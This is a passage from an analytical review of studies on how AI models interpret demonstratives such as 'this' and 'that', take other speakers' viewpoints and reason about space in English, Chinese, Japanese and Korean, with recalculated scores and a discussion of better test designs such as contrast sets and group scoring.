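These figures are lower than ordinary guessing would produce. With four options, a model that ignored the question would be right 25% of the time. The abstract mentions a "pair-to-pair question structure" but gives neither the scoring rule nor the score expected from chance, both of which are needed to interpret the figures.

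An answer may have counted only if the model also got one or more matched questions right, which would lower scores sharply. If four questions had to be right together and a model answered each correctly 37% of the time, independently of the others, it would get credit for 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37, or just under 2%. That is poor but better than chance, since guessing among four options would earn credit 0.4% of the time. If only two questions had to be right, the same score would mean the model answered each correctly about 14% of the time, which is below the 25% expected from guessing.

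The other possibility is that the models were consistently wrong. A model that always interpreted "this" from its own position would fail nearly every question that required the other person's position, even with ordinary scoring. Such failures would be strong evidence of a problem with viewpoint. They would also show that the model understood the two words well, because otherwise it could not reverse them so reliably.

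The abstract draws a much larger conclusion, that the models lack the distinction between self and other, which it calls "an essential aspect of self-awareness". An accuracy of 2% can't support this unless we also know the scoring rule and how people do on the same questions, and the abstract reports no results from people. In the German experiment with two balls, the children seldom got both answers right, but it doesn't follow that they can't tell themselves from others.

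### Viewpoint in conversation and in "come" and "go"

Older studies looked at words that depend on a viewpoint but did not ask about distance. They used models that are now obsolete, so they are mainly of historical interest.

*PUB*, a collection of pragmatics tests by Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues (2024), includes 2,000 yes-or-no questions about short conversations containing deictic words. The researchers argued that these questions require no knowledge of the world, so the models' weak results must come from poor pragmatic ability. Ruling out missing world knowledge still leaves other explanations, such as a model losing track of the conversation or preferring to answer "yes". The overall score also can't show whether space was the problem, because the researchers selected the questions using a list of deictic terms, a class that includes "me" and "now" as well as "here".

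Their data also show that people disagreed with the answer key, though less than they disagreed with Llama 2 70B, one of the better models. The phi coefficient, which measures agreement between two sets of yes-or-no answers, is 0 when they agree no more than chance and 1 when they agree completely. It was 0.685 between people and the key, and 0.544 between people and the model. If "yes" and "no" were equally common in each set of answers, those values would mean that people agreed with the key about 84% of the time and with the model about 77%.

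"Come" and "go" get closer to isolating viewpoint. They describe the same movement, but "come" requires someone important to the conversation or story to be at the destination. In an example from *ProSPer* (Masis and Anderson, 2021), Rick has heard that Aunt Emily is having furniture delivered and tells her he thought he would "come by" to help. "Come" fits because Emily will be there.

Masis and Anderson removed the verb from passages like this and asked 300 people and several language models to choose between the original verb and a close competitor. People were right between 77% and 88% of the time, except on a set chosen because the models had done worst on it, where people scored 47.2%. RoBERTa, a 2019 model that reads the text on both sides of a gap, did about as well as people on the ordinary passages. It made somewhat different mistakes, doing best with written genres such as fiction,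 while people did best with conversation.

This suggests that a model can learn to follow a viewpoint to some extent from text alone. However, "come by and see" is a common phrase, and Masis and Anderson could not rule out that a model fills the gap from the neighbouring words without working out where Emily is. The passages came from existing texts, so the researchers could not swap Rick and Emily and leave everything else the same, as the plate task does with its speakers.

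### Turning around in a room

Two studies from 2026 removed the demonstratives instead and asked about space directly.

Chen, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Localization*, gave 14 vision-language models panoramic pictures that show a whole room at once. Some of their questions can be answered from the picture as it is, while others require the model to imagine standing somewhere else. For instance, the model stands at the cabinet, faces the table, turns 90 degrees clockwise and has to name what is now in front of it. The table compares the average accuracy with the researchers' estimate of chance:

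| Question | Average accuracy (%) | Chance (%) | Best model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which object is closest to the trash can? | 23.3 | 5.0 | 30.5 |
| In which direction is the fridge from the trash can? | 13.5 | 12.5 | 17.4 |
| What is in front of you after you turn? | 7.1 | 6.7 | 17.5 |
| What is nearest to your back when you stand at the cabinet? | 21.0 | 18.5 | 26.3 |
| What is visible when your field of view is limited? | 57.6 | 50.0 | 83.7 |

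Chen and his co-authors describe a gap between perception and reasoning from a changed viewpoint, and contrast the 57.6% in the last row with the 7.1% for turning. Most of that difference arises because the two tasks have different numbers of possible answers. On average, the models scored less than eight percentage points above chance in the last row and less than one point above chance for turning.

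The second row is the most useful for separating space from viewpoint. Its questions involve no imagined movement, yet the models were hardly better than chance at them. A model that can't work out the direction from one object to another in the picture will also fail after an imaginary turn, even if it has no separate problem with viewpoints. The low scores for turning therefore don't show that the models have such a problem. Distance was the exception, with an average well above chance, and "this" and "that" depend mostly on distance.

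The scores also depend on the scoring method. When an answer had to match the key exactly, the average over all tasks was 24.1% instead of 28.9%, and one model, LLaVA-OneVision, lost more than 20 points. It had the best score of any model on the question about what is behind the observer, but only 8.9% on the two-option questions about visibility. It is very unlikely to have been that bad at seeing, so it probably gave answers in a form that the scoring did not accept.

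The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, with rewards for right answers and for keeping to the format. With their main set of rewards, its accuracy rose from 5.1% to 42.8% on turning and from 14.5% to 47.2% on directions, but only from 20.7% to 30.9% on the view from another position. The model's design evidently did not prevent it from learning much of this. No picture was in both the training and test sets, but all the pictures came from the same 26 indoor environments, so the model may have learned some of the layouts. The choice of rewards also mattered a great deal. A version trained with an older rule for rewarding the format did no better on average than the untrained model.

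None of the 14 models is among the strongest available today. In *CueClash*, Claude Opus 5.5 judged spatial relations almost perfectly when given coordinates instead of a picture, so the older models may have struggled with rooms partly because they had trouble interpreting panoramas.

### Looking for space inside the model

A wrong answer doesn't show whether a model lacks information about space or has it and fails to use it. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to find out by examining the models' internal activity. They used linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to predict a quantity (such as an object's position) from the numbers a model computes while it reads. The usual measure of success, R², is 1 for perfect prediction and about 0 when the formula does no better than always predicting the average.

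The problems were in text only and came in three kinds. In one, the model had to combine statements like "A is left of B" and "B is above C". In another, it followed a series of turns and reported which way it was facing. In the third, it followed a series of movements and reported where it ended up. The models had to answer immediately with a single symbol. These are the English results for two models trained to follow instructions:

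| | Qwen2.5 7B, right answers (%) | Qwen2.5 7B, R² | Llama 3 8B, right answers (%) | Llama 3 8B, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between objects | 49 | 0.37 | 4 | 0.38 |
| Direction faced after turns | 28 | about 0 | 2 | about 0 |
| Position after movements | 62 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.39 |

The probes could partly recover relations and positions but not the direction faced. This matches the first model's answers, which were near chance for directions. An and colleagues conclude that neither model keeps track of its heading in a form it can use.

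Llama 3 8B almost never gave the right answer, although the probes recovered as much about positions from it as from Qwen2.5 7B. Its scores are so far below chance that it probably did not answer in the required form. Someone who looked only at the answers would have wrongly concluded that it had no information about positions. Dong and colleagues found a similar split with a control question, without looking inside the model.

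A successful probe shows that a model contains the information, but not that it uses it. To test for use, the researchers directly changed the activity inside Qwen2.5 7B, which shifted its answers about positions in the expected direction. They also report that removing certain features lowered accuracy on headings by 29%, which is odd because the model was guessing and had no detectable record of its heading. An and colleagues acknowledge that linear probes can miss information stored in a more complicated form, and that larger models may differ.

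A missing sense of direction would matter more for "left" and "right" than for "this" and "that". If Irie turns her back to the table, her left and right are reversed, but the plate beside her is still the near one. To interpret "this plate" when she says it, a model needs to know where she is, but usually not which way she is facing. Facing matters when it shows which object she is attending to, as it did with the cartoon alien. A model's failure on rotation tasks therefore doesn't by itself show that it will misinterpret demonstratives.

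### Which difficulty each result isolates

Few of these tests vary one difficulty and hold the other two constant:

| Test | What the model had to work out | What a failure could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Control question by Dong and colleagues | whether the object is close to its own character | space or viewpoint, but the models succeeded |
| Demonstratives in the same study, with nearness stated | the pronoun and the demonstrative | mostly the words, once errors with "I" and "you" are set aside |
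| "Come" and "go" | who is at the destination | viewpoint, unless the model used common phrases |
| Turning in a panoramic room | directions from an imagined position | space or viewpoint |
| Direction faced after a series of turns | a heading, from text | keeping track of orientation |
| Deictic questions in *PUB* | several kinds of reference | any of the three, or something else |

The experiment by Watanabe and colleagues belongs between the first two rows. The vision-language models saw one disk on a table and chose a demonstrative for it, and their choices shifted less with distance than people's do. Viewpoint can't explain this difference, because there was no second person's viewpoint to consider. The models had to judge the distance from a picture, so the difficulty could be with either space or the words.

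The evidence is strongest for a difficulty with the words themselves, specifically with using the model's knowledge of distance to choose between them. Most of this evidence comes from three models from 2024 and 2025 that had to answer immediately, but the plate task also supports this explanation. In that task, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell far more when "that" replaced "this" than when Irie replaced Ava as the speaker, while people showed the opposite pattern. So another person's viewpoint was the main obstacle for people but not for GPT-5.1.

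## Do models follow the conventions of the language they are asked in?

In the plate task, English speakers had more trouble with Irie's viewpoint than with the words "this" and "that", while Chinese speakers, answering the same questions in Chinese, showed the opposite pattern. Wang and colleagues conclude that people interpret demonstratives by the conventions of their own language, whereas models answer much the same way in both languages and may be reasoning in an English way even when they reply in Chinese. People's answers do differ between the languages, but the models' answers differ too, in some cases far more, and little about the models' answers is specifically English.

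### Two words or three

Some languages have two basic demonstratives and others have three:

| Language | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | this | | that |
| Chinese | zhè | | nà |
| Japanese | kono | sono | ano |
| Korean | i | geu | jeo |
| Spanish | este | ese | aquel |

The middle words differ in meaning across languages. Watanabe and colleagues cite the linguist Holger Diessel, who describes Spanish "ese" as a word for things at an intermediate distance and Japanese "sono" as a word for things near the addressee. Both descriptions are simplifications. Many Japanese speakers in the memory game, for example, never used "sono" for a disk beside the addressee. Japanese and Korean both have three demonstratives, but at a middle distance Japanese speakers tended to use "sono", while Korean speakers used "jeo", their far word. A model that had learned only that "geu" comes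 between "i" and "jeo" would wrongly choose "geu" at that distance.

### How Chinese speakers answered

In the Chinese version of the plate task, the answerer plays Li Bing, and Wang Ming stands at the other end of the table. These are the percentages of expected answers from the 40 people in each language who saw only demonstratives:

| | Own "this"/"zhè" | Own "that"/"nà" | Other person's "this"/"zhè" | Other person's "that"/"nà" |
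|---|---|---|---|---|
| English speakers | 76.5 | 81.5 | 62.5 | 64 |
| Chinese speakers | 84.5 | 52 | 86 | 53 |

Chinese speakers interpreted "zhè" equally well whoever said it. With "nà", they were almost evenly divided over which end plate was gone.

Wang and colleagues summarise this with their symmetry index, where 0 means a perfect swap. For a Chinese speaker's own "zhè" and "nà", the percentages for "1 and 3" and "2 and 3" were 10.5 and 84.5, then 52 and 44.5. The index is therefore

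(|10.5 − 44.5| + |84.5 − 52|) / (10.5 + 52 + 84.5 + 44.5) = 66.5 / 191.5, or about 0.35.

The same comparison in English gave 0.03. When the speaker changed and the word stayed the same, the Chinese index was 0.01 for both words, compared with 0.17 and 0.16 in English. Wang and colleagues conclude that Chinese speakers switch viewpoints fluently but draw a weaker contrast between near and far.

The result for "zhè" supports the part about viewpoints, but the result for "nà" doesn't, because an even split gives an index near 0 even if everyone ignores who is speaking. Changing the speaker shifted only about eight percentage points of the answers to "nà" from one pair to the other.

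### High context and low context

Wang and colleagues explain the difference by communicative style. They draw on a theory by Edward T. Hall, who classed English as "low-context", meaning that speakers tend to be explicit, and Chinese as "high-context", meaning that speakers leave more to the situation. They give the example of a recipe, which might call for 200 grams of sugar in English but for "shì liàng", an appropriate amount, in Chinese. By analogy, English speakers would distinguish "this" from "that", while Chinese speakers would tolerate ambiguity in "nà" and pay more attention to the other person.

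The study did not measure communicative style, and comparing two languages cannot isolate its effect because they differ in too many other ways. There is also evidence against both parts of the explanation.

In the memory game, Chinese speakers mixed the two words less than English speakers did, which suggests that they don't generally tolerate ambiguity between near and far. Watanabe and colleagues report how far the human answers in that game were from an even split. These figures imply that Chinese speakers said "zhè" about 96% of the time for the nearest disks, 15% for the middle ones and 3% for the farthest. (The same calculation for English gives 72%, 17% and 9%, which matches the published figures.) So the even split over "nà" may have more to do with the written question. Chinese has no word for "the", and speakers sometimes use "nà" similarly, to refer to something already identified.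 When nobody is pointing, "nà pán shuǐguǒ" could then mean either the near plate or the far one. This explanation is incomplete, because it would also allow the middle plate, which people almost never chose.

The English speakers also had trouble with viewpoints when the sentence contained no demonstrative. When Irie said "my plate", only 81% gave the expected answer, compared with 97.5% of Chinese speakers when Wang Ming said the equivalent. For "this plate of mine", the figures were 69.5% and 100%. No convention about "this" could make Irie's "my plate" refer to Ava's, so some of the English participants must have lost track of who was speaking or which plate was whose. The English speakers were recruited on Prolific and the Chinese speakers on Credamo, and each kind of question went to a different group of 40, so the gap could partly reflect who took the survey and how carefully they read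 it. A real difference between English and Chinese is still possible, since Coventry and colleagues found that the addressee's position affects the choice of demonstrative in some languages.

### Do the models answer alike in both languages?

Wang and colleagues' main example is Gemini 2.5 Pro. If we count answers that name only the expected end plate as well as those that name the full pair, Gemini scored 64%, 58%, 40% and 38% on the four versions of the question in English, and 68%, 62%, 40% and 44% in Chinese. The scores in the two languages differ by at most six percentage points on any version.

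But Gemini is one of five models, and pooling the answers hides some of the variation even there. A fuller comparison is the share of answers that would have to change for the English and Chinese distributions to match (half the sum of the absolute differences). Calculated from the published table, with the correction to Qwen3 Max's misplaced row, it is as follows:

| | Own "this" | Own "that" | Other's "this" | Other's "that" | Average |
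|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 29.5 | 27.5 | 12 | 20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 10 | 22 | 10 | 28 | 17.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70 | 40 | 88 | 34 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32 | 14 | 10 | 18 | 18.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 34 | 32 | 50 | 48 | 41 |
| Qwen3 Max | 34 | 20 | 6 | 16 | 19 |

Every model's answers differed between the languages about as much as people's did, or much more. For GPT-5.1, Gemini and Qwen3 Max, some of the difference may be noise, because each figure is based on only five questions per language. Noise can't explain the differences for Claude or DeepSeek. DeepSeek's most common wrong pair, "1 and 2", made up 34% of its English answers but 3.5% of its Chinese ones.

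Claude's English and Chinese answers differed most when the other person said "this". In English, it answered "1 and 3" 48% of the time and "1" another 14%, so it usually removed the plate near Irie, as expected. In Chinese, it never gave either answer, and 60% of the time it answered "2", the plate that should have been removed. When Claude itself said "zhè" ("this"), it also answered "2" 54% of the time, which is correct but incomplete. So in Chinese, Claude seems to have interpreted "zhè" from its own side of the table whoever was speaking. A general preference for "2" doesn't explain this, because Claude never gave that answer when Wang Ming said "my plate". Claude therefore took the other person's viewpoint in English but not in Chinese, which is the reverse of the difference found in humans.

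Wang and colleagues give another example from the questions in which a demonstrative and a pronoun agree. They write that Claude's answers were nearly identical across languages, with 94% naming the expected end for its own "that" and 94% for Irie's. But in their tables, both figures are for English, and the Chinese figures are 62% and 100%.

On these questions, two models, like people, gave the expected answer much more often in Chinese than in English. GPT-5.1 went from 51% in English to 83.5% in Chinese and Qwen3 Max from 42.5% to 78.5%, while people went from 81% to 99%. This may not reflect a cultural convention, because the Chinese wording, roughly "my this plate", is an everyday phrase, while "this plate of mine" is rather unusual in English.

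### What option 4 hides

Frequent use of "All of the above" makes a model's answers in two languages look alike even if it interprets the words differently. When the other person said "this", Qwen3 Max chose "All of the above" (option 4) in 76% of its English answers and 70% of its Chinese ones. The two distributions of answers therefore had to overlap by at least 70%, however Qwen interpreted the words.

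The answers that remain are often too few to show whether a model follows a convention. Testing whether a model is divided over "nà", as Chinese speakers were, requires answers that name only one end of the table. Qwen gave six of these in 100 answers to "nà". When both cues were present, its use of option 4 in Chinese fell to zero, and only then did it do much better in Chinese than in English.

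GPT-5.1 and Gemini gave enough answers for a comparison. GPT-5.1 named the expected end in 45 of 48 such answers to "nà" and Gemini in 53 of 54, whereas Chinese speakers did so 54% of the time. The models' greater consistency is the best support in the data for the claim that models don't reproduce the Chinese pattern.

It isn't good evidence that they reason in English, though. A model that treated "nà" as a translation of "that" would answer this way, but so would one that had learned from Chinese text that "nà" is for far things, which is how Chinese speakers used it in the memory game. Wang and colleagues also point out that models, like English speakers, did better when the answerer was the speaker. But GPT-5.1 did slightly better in Chinese when Wang Ming was speaking. Where the other person's viewpoint was harder, it may just be because taking that viewpoint requires an extra step,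 as it would in any language.

### A disk on a rendered table

While the plate task tests how models interpret demonstratives, Watanabe and colleagues tested how vision-language models choose them. They turned the memory game into 60 computer-generated images. Each shows a disk with a coloured shape, placed 0.25, 1.5 or 2.75 metres away on a long black table. The models had to describe it in three words, such as "This red circle", in English, Chinese, Japanese or Korean.

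The researchers tested two sizes each of Gemma 3 (Google) and Qwen3-VL (Alibaba). They chose open models because they needed the probability of each demonstrative, not just the word the model produced. For English, they divided the probability of "this" by the combined probability of "this" and "that". They compared the result with the proportions of people who chose each word in the original game.

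People's choices shift steadily with distance. In Japanese, people most often chose "kono" for the nearest disk, "sono" for the middle one and "ano" for the farthest. Qwen3-VL 32B's top choice was "kono" at every distance, and the other three models' was always "sono". Apart from Qwen3-VL 32B in Japanese, no model gave the far word ("ano" in Japanese, "jeo" in Korean) as much as 5%, even for a disk almost three metres away.

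Watanabe and colleagues don't explain why the models avoid the far words. It may be because they learn mostly from text, where "sono" and "geu" usually refer back to something already mentioned, while "jeo" is mainly for things the speaker can see and point at.

For English and Chinese, the probabilities of the near word can be estimated from the published Jensen–Shannon distances. They are given here as percentages. Where two values fit the distance, the table lists both:

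| | "this", 0.25 m | 1.5 m | 2.75 m | "zhè", 0.25 m | 1.5 m | 2.75 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72 | 17 | 9 | 96 | 15 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94 | 92 | 88 | 85 | 88 | no result |
| Gemma 3 12B | 97 | 98 | 97 | 85 | 81 | 78 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 99 | 11 or 25 | 7 or 12 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 96 | 73 | 69 | 8 | 1 or 39 | 2 or 6 |

(The models' English figures for the nearest disk could also be between 30% and 42%. For every model except Qwen3-VL 8B, that would mean using "this" less for near disks than for far ones, which is unlikely.)

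The two Gemma models hardly responded to distance in either language. Qwen3-VL 8B responded strongly in English and not at all in Chinese, where it always preferred "zhè". The larger Qwen3-VL model nearly always preferred "nà", even for a disk 25 centimetres away. Because the two Qwen models preferred opposite words, they can't both have been applying an English convention to Chinese.

### Worse than a random choice?

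The table below gives the average Jensen–Shannon distance from people in each language, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The last row is for a uniform distribution, in which every demonstrative is equally likely.

| | Japanese | Korean | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.608 | 0.871 | 0.504 | no result |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.582 | 0.731 | 0.633 | 0.506 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.665 | 0.920 | 0.154 | 0.650 |
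| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.506 | 0.745 | 0.444 | 0.373 |
| Uniform | 0.493 | 0.554 | 0.296 | 0.421 |

Only two of the 15 results, Qwen3-VL 8B in English and Qwen3-VL 32B in Chinese, are better than uniform. The Chinese result is weak evidence that the model follows Chinese conventions, since a model that favors "nà" at every distance will match people's preference at two of the three.

The uniform baseline is hard to beat in English because English speakers are inconsistent. A model that always chose the most common English response at each distance would average about 0.305, slightly worse than uniform, because it would follow the convention without reproducing the variation among speakers. Korean speakers were much more consistent, so this doesn't explain the poor Korean results. At 0.25 metres, Qwen3-VL 8B's distance from Korean speakers' choices was 0.985, meaning it almost never chose the word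 they used for a disk right in front of them.

Watanabe and colleagues also excluded every image whose colour and shape the model did not name correctly. Qwen3-VL 8B named both correctly for 50 of the 60 images in English, but Gemma 3 4B did so for only 12 in Japanese and 12 in Chinese. The researchers suggest that poor recognition leads to poor choice of demonstratives, and report a correlation of −0.40 between the number of images recognised and the distance between the models' answers and people's. With only 15 results, this correlation could easily be due to chance.

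The prompt is another weakness. The researchers used only one, and it listed the permitted words in a fixed order, so a preference for a word can't be separated from a preference for its place in the list. They wrote it in English and had Gemini translate it, but the Japanese and Korean translations included only the near and far words, so they had to add "sono" and "geu" themselves. All four models are also small by current standards and had to answer without reasoning first, so the results are little evidence of what the strongest models would do.

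### Better evidence for an English habit

The clearest sign that models apply English conventions in other languages comes from "in front of" and "behind". *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced COMFORT, a test of the frames of reference that such words depend on.

Suppose a speaker is looking at a blue ball with a red ball beyond it. English speakers say the red ball is behind the blue one, as if the blue ball faced them. Hausa speakers usually say it is in front, as if the blue ball faced the same way they do. Tamil speakers use front and back as English speakers do, but they rotate the whole frame of reference, so left and right are also swapped.

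Lee and colleagues showed GPT-4o pictures of two objects and asked whether one was to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind the other, in 109 languages. They then measured how far its answers departed from each convention. Lower numbers mean a better fit:

| | English convention | Tamil convention | Hausa convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in English | 35.8 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Questions in Tamil | 40.4 | 55.2 | 51.1 |
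| Questions in Hausa | 41.0 | 56.1 | 53.0 |

The English convention fitted the models' answers best in all three languages. Unlike the plate task, this test can distinguish answers that follow the English convention from those that follow the Tamil or Hausa one, because the conventions predict different answers to the same question.

The study has its own limits. The researchers machine-translated the questions and checked them by translating them back, and they took the human conventions from earlier studies instead of testing speakers on the same pictures. Hausa also permits the English-like interpretation, although speakers use it less. Spanish shares the English convention, so GPT-4o may have learned the most widespread way of describing pictures. Lee and colleagues suspect that machine-translated captions in the training data are partly responsible. If so, the training data could contain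 a great deal of Hausa text about pictures that follows English usage.

### Viewpoints in eight languages

Models' scores also differ between languages on tasks that don't involve convention. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on written descriptions of household scenes in eight languages. On questions that required a change of viewpoint or direction, GPT-4o scored 32.4% in English, 30.9% in Chinese and 36.3% in Korean, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 21.3% in English to 1.3% in Korean. On average, models scored slightly higher in Chinese, Japanese and Korean (16.8%) than in English, Spanish and German (14.8%), so English had no general advantage.

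Some of these scores reflect a tendency to favor one answer. On one yes-or-no task, Qwen2.5 7B was right 90% of the time in English but only 0% to 3% of the time in most other languages. It seems to have switched its preferred answer rather than lost spatial ability. The questions were also hard for people. In a small pilot with at least three native speakers per language, nobody got a single viewpoint question right without taking notes, though skipped questions counted as wrong.

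An and colleagues wrote their spatial problems separately in English, Chinese and Arabic instead of translating them, and found that results depended moderately on the language. Language mattered least when the model had to track a position through a series of movements. A model could therefore represent positions similarly in every language but connect them differently to words such as "zhè" and "nà". Similar answers in two languages may come from that shared representation, without any reasoning in English.

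## How can a test separate interpretation from an answering strategy?

When a model answers "All of the above" in the plate task, it may have misunderstood "that plate", hedged because it wasn't sure which plate the speaker meant, or picked its usual option without interpreting the phrase. The answer is the same in all three cases. A better test would include questions for which these explanations predict different answers.

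Psychologists call a test valid if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank point out that a more valid test need not be an easier one. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but it still tests arithmetic. Putting the same sums into a story means the test also measures something else. A redesigned plate task should remove such extra demands without making the words easier to interpret.

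### Changing one word

If two questions differ in one small detail that changes the right answer, anyone who ignores that detail will answer both the same way and get at least one wrong.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a general procedure. Experts slightly edit a question from an existing test so that the right answer changes. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model gets credit only if it answers every question in the set correctly.

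They made contrast sets for ten tests, including one for parsers, programs that work out the grammar of a sentence. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase starting with "with" belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". A parser that scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark got both sentences of such a pair right only 17.3% of the time. It apparently attached the phrase to the same one of the two words whatever came after "with". Doing so often gives the right answer on ordinary sentences, so a standard benchmark score hardly reveals it.

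The edited questions might just have been harder, so the researchers answered samples from four of the tests themselves. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, while the models' scores on the same tests fell by 4.6 to 15.2 points.

Most edits took one to three minutes, so the method is quick. Its main limit is that nobody can write every variation of a question. Gardner and colleagues therefore say that a contrast set can show that a model lacks an ability but can't confirm that the model has it.

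The plate task already has matched questions, since each scene comes in four versions that differ only in the demonstrative or the speaker. The matching was meant to show how often a model gets all four versions of a scene right, but Wang and colleagues report the answers to each version separately, so their tables don't include that figure.

### All four or nothing

Group scoring gives credit only when every answer in a set is correct. Someone who guesses among four options gets one question right 25% of the time, but gets all four questions in a set right only 0.39% of the time (0.25⁴).

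In the plate task, a more realistic guesser knows that one of the end plates is gone and tosses a coin to decide which. The table compares several ways of answering:

| Answerer | Average per question (%) | All four versions right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses among four single options | 25 | 0.39 |
| Tosses a coin between the end plates | 50 | 6.25 |
| Always answers from their own side of the table | 50 | 0 |
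| Always chooses option 4 | 0 | 0 |
| English speakers | 71.1 | about 25, if answers are independent |
| GPT-5.1 | 48 | about 4, if answers are independent |

The figure for English speakers is the product of their four rates, 0.765 × 0.815 × 0.625 × 0.64, or about 0.25. By this rule, fluent speakers would fail about three quarters of the sets.

But their answers probably weren't independent. Each person answered all four versions of all five scenes, and someone who lost track of Irie's viewpoint once would be likely to do so again. If the same people made most of the mistakes, the rate could be as high as 62.5%, the lowest score on any of the four versions. If different people failed on different versions, it could be well below 25%. Calculating the actual rate would require each person's answers. For GPT-5.1, the highest possible rate is 30%.

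Group scoring also discards useful information. Someone who always answers from their own side understands both words but gets the same zero as someone who always chooses option 4. Scoring the versions in pairs keeps this information. Two versions with the same speaker and different words make a word pair, and two with the same word and different speakers make a speaker pair. Someone who always answers from their own side gets the word pair right when they are the speaker and fails every other pair. Someone who thinks "that" means the middle plate fails both word pairs but gets the speaker pair for "this" right.

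### How strict should the rule be?

Researchers who test models on pictures have argued about the strictness of group scoring. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses sets of two pictures and two captions. The captions contain the same words in a different order. For example, one describes a tree in a shopping cart and the other a shopping cart in a tree. A model gives four ratings, one for how well each caption fits each picture, and gets credit only if it rates both correct combinations higher than both wrong ones. Random ratings achieve this one time in six, because any of six pairs of ratings could be the two highest and only one of those pairs is correct.

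People scored 85.5% and the best model at the time scored 14.5%, slightly below chance. When both pictures came from the same photo series, most models scored zero. Thrush and colleagues took this to mean that the models always preferred one picture regardless of the caption, or one caption regardless of the picture, which is the kind of habit group scoring is good at detecting.

In *Test-Time Matching*, Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) argued that the rule underestimates models. Suppose a model rates the correct picture-caption pairs 0.9 and 0.5 and the wrong pairs 0.6 and 0.3. It fails because 0.5 is less than 0.6. But if it had to give each picture a different caption, it would match them correctly, since 0.9 + 0.5 is more than 0.6 + 0.3. They gave credit whenever the correct matching had the higher total. GPT-4.1's score rose from 69.75% to 91.38%, which they describe as the first result above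 human performance.

That comparison is unfair to people because the human score of 85.5% comes from the old rule. The new rule raises the score expected by chance from one in six to one in two. Any set that passes the old rule also passes the new one, so the same human answers would score at least 85.5% under the new rule.

The new rule also uses the fact that each caption belongs to a different picture, which was not available to the model when it rated each combination. This may be acceptable for captions. In a test of demonstratives, the equivalent is assuming that "this plate" and "that plate" are different plates, which is the contrast the test is supposed to examine. The strict rule, applied to pairs, is the better choice there.

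### Moving and removing the options

Rotating the options shows whether a model keeps choosing option 4, "All of the above", because of its content or because it is last in the list. "All of the above" only makes sense at the end of a list, so it would have to be reworded as "all three plates" in the rotated versions. Using every rotation makes the test four times as long.

Changing the labels is easier but doesn't achieve the same thing. When Xu and colleagues replaced the letters in their "select all that apply" questions with numbers, the share of exact matches rose from 33.0% to 35.5%, but the models' preference for certain positions got stronger.

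A test can remove one option and record how the model answers without it. If GPT-5.1 gave the expected pair whenever option 4 was missing, it must have been able to work out the referent. If it chose between the end plates at random, it probably couldn't. But models tend to pick something from any list, even one with no right answer, so their answers only show which of the remaining options they are most likely to choose.

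A more drastic test removes the question and keeps the options. Balepur and colleagues advise anyone who publishes a multiple-choice test to report a model's score on this version alongside the score expected from guessing. A low score doesn't rule out clues in the options, because a model can miss clues that it would learn to use with training. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, gave a small model, Qwen3 4B, only the ten options of each question in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It chose the right one 23% of the time, and 41% after training on this task. On GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag that other researchers had selected to reduce such clues, a trained model scored 93%. These results don't show that models use the clues when they can also read the question.

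The options in the plate task are the same for every version of a scene, so this baseline would reveal a favourite option and little else. Removing or changing only the speaker's instruction would be more informative:

- If the question leaves out both the instruction and "Done!", nobody has eaten anything and "All of the above" is correct. A model that gives this answer with and without the instruction may be ignoring it.
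- If Ava says "Eat one of the plates of fruit", one plate is gone but nobody can know which. How often a model chooses option 4 here indicates what it does when it really can't identify the referent.

### Several answers or one at a time

The original prompt left it unclear whether a model could list several numbers. Adding a sentence such as "More than one plate may be left; list every plate that is" would easily fix this. Models may still list too few plates, since those tested by Xu and colleagues were told that at least two options were right and still chose too few.

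Stating the exact number helped those models much more. But in the plate task, "Two plates are left" would reveal that one has been removed and rule out option 4. Only three pairs would remain possible, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The question would then test little besides whether the model can identify which plate the speaker meant. That could be an advantage, though the scores would not be comparable with those from the original task.

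Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each plate ("Is the plate near Ava still on the table?") removes both the list and the fallback. Xu and colleagues tried this with seven open-weight models and compared it with selecting every option whose probability was high enough. With yes-or-no questions, the share of exact matches rose from 3% to 25% for Phi-3 7B and from 6% to 26% for Qwen2.5 14B. It fell from 9% to 0.1% for a small DeepSeek model, which answered yes to nearly everything and missed the correct number of options by an average of almost six per question.

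Asking each question in both directions would reveal a bias toward yes, because a model that says yes to both "Is the plate near Ava still on the table?" and "Has someone eaten the plate near Ava?" contradicts itself. With three plates, each version of a scene would need six questions. Even without the reversed questions, the yes-or-no method needed more than nine times as many model runs as the method it was compared with.

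### Answers in the model's own words

Another way to remove the list is to let the model write its own answer. This makes grading difficult because people can phrase a right answer in many ways. Chandak and colleagues used a method they call answer matching. The model being tested gets only the question. A second model then gets the question, the answer and a reference answer, and checks whether the two answers mean the same thing.

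To compare methods, they had Qwen2.5 7B answer difficult questions from MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check. They then measured how well each method's verdicts agreed with the program's verdicts on the freely written answers. The measure, Scott's π, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

| Method | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|
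| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| A separate yes-or-no question for each option | 0.43 |
| The option with the highest probability, without showing the list | 0.07 |
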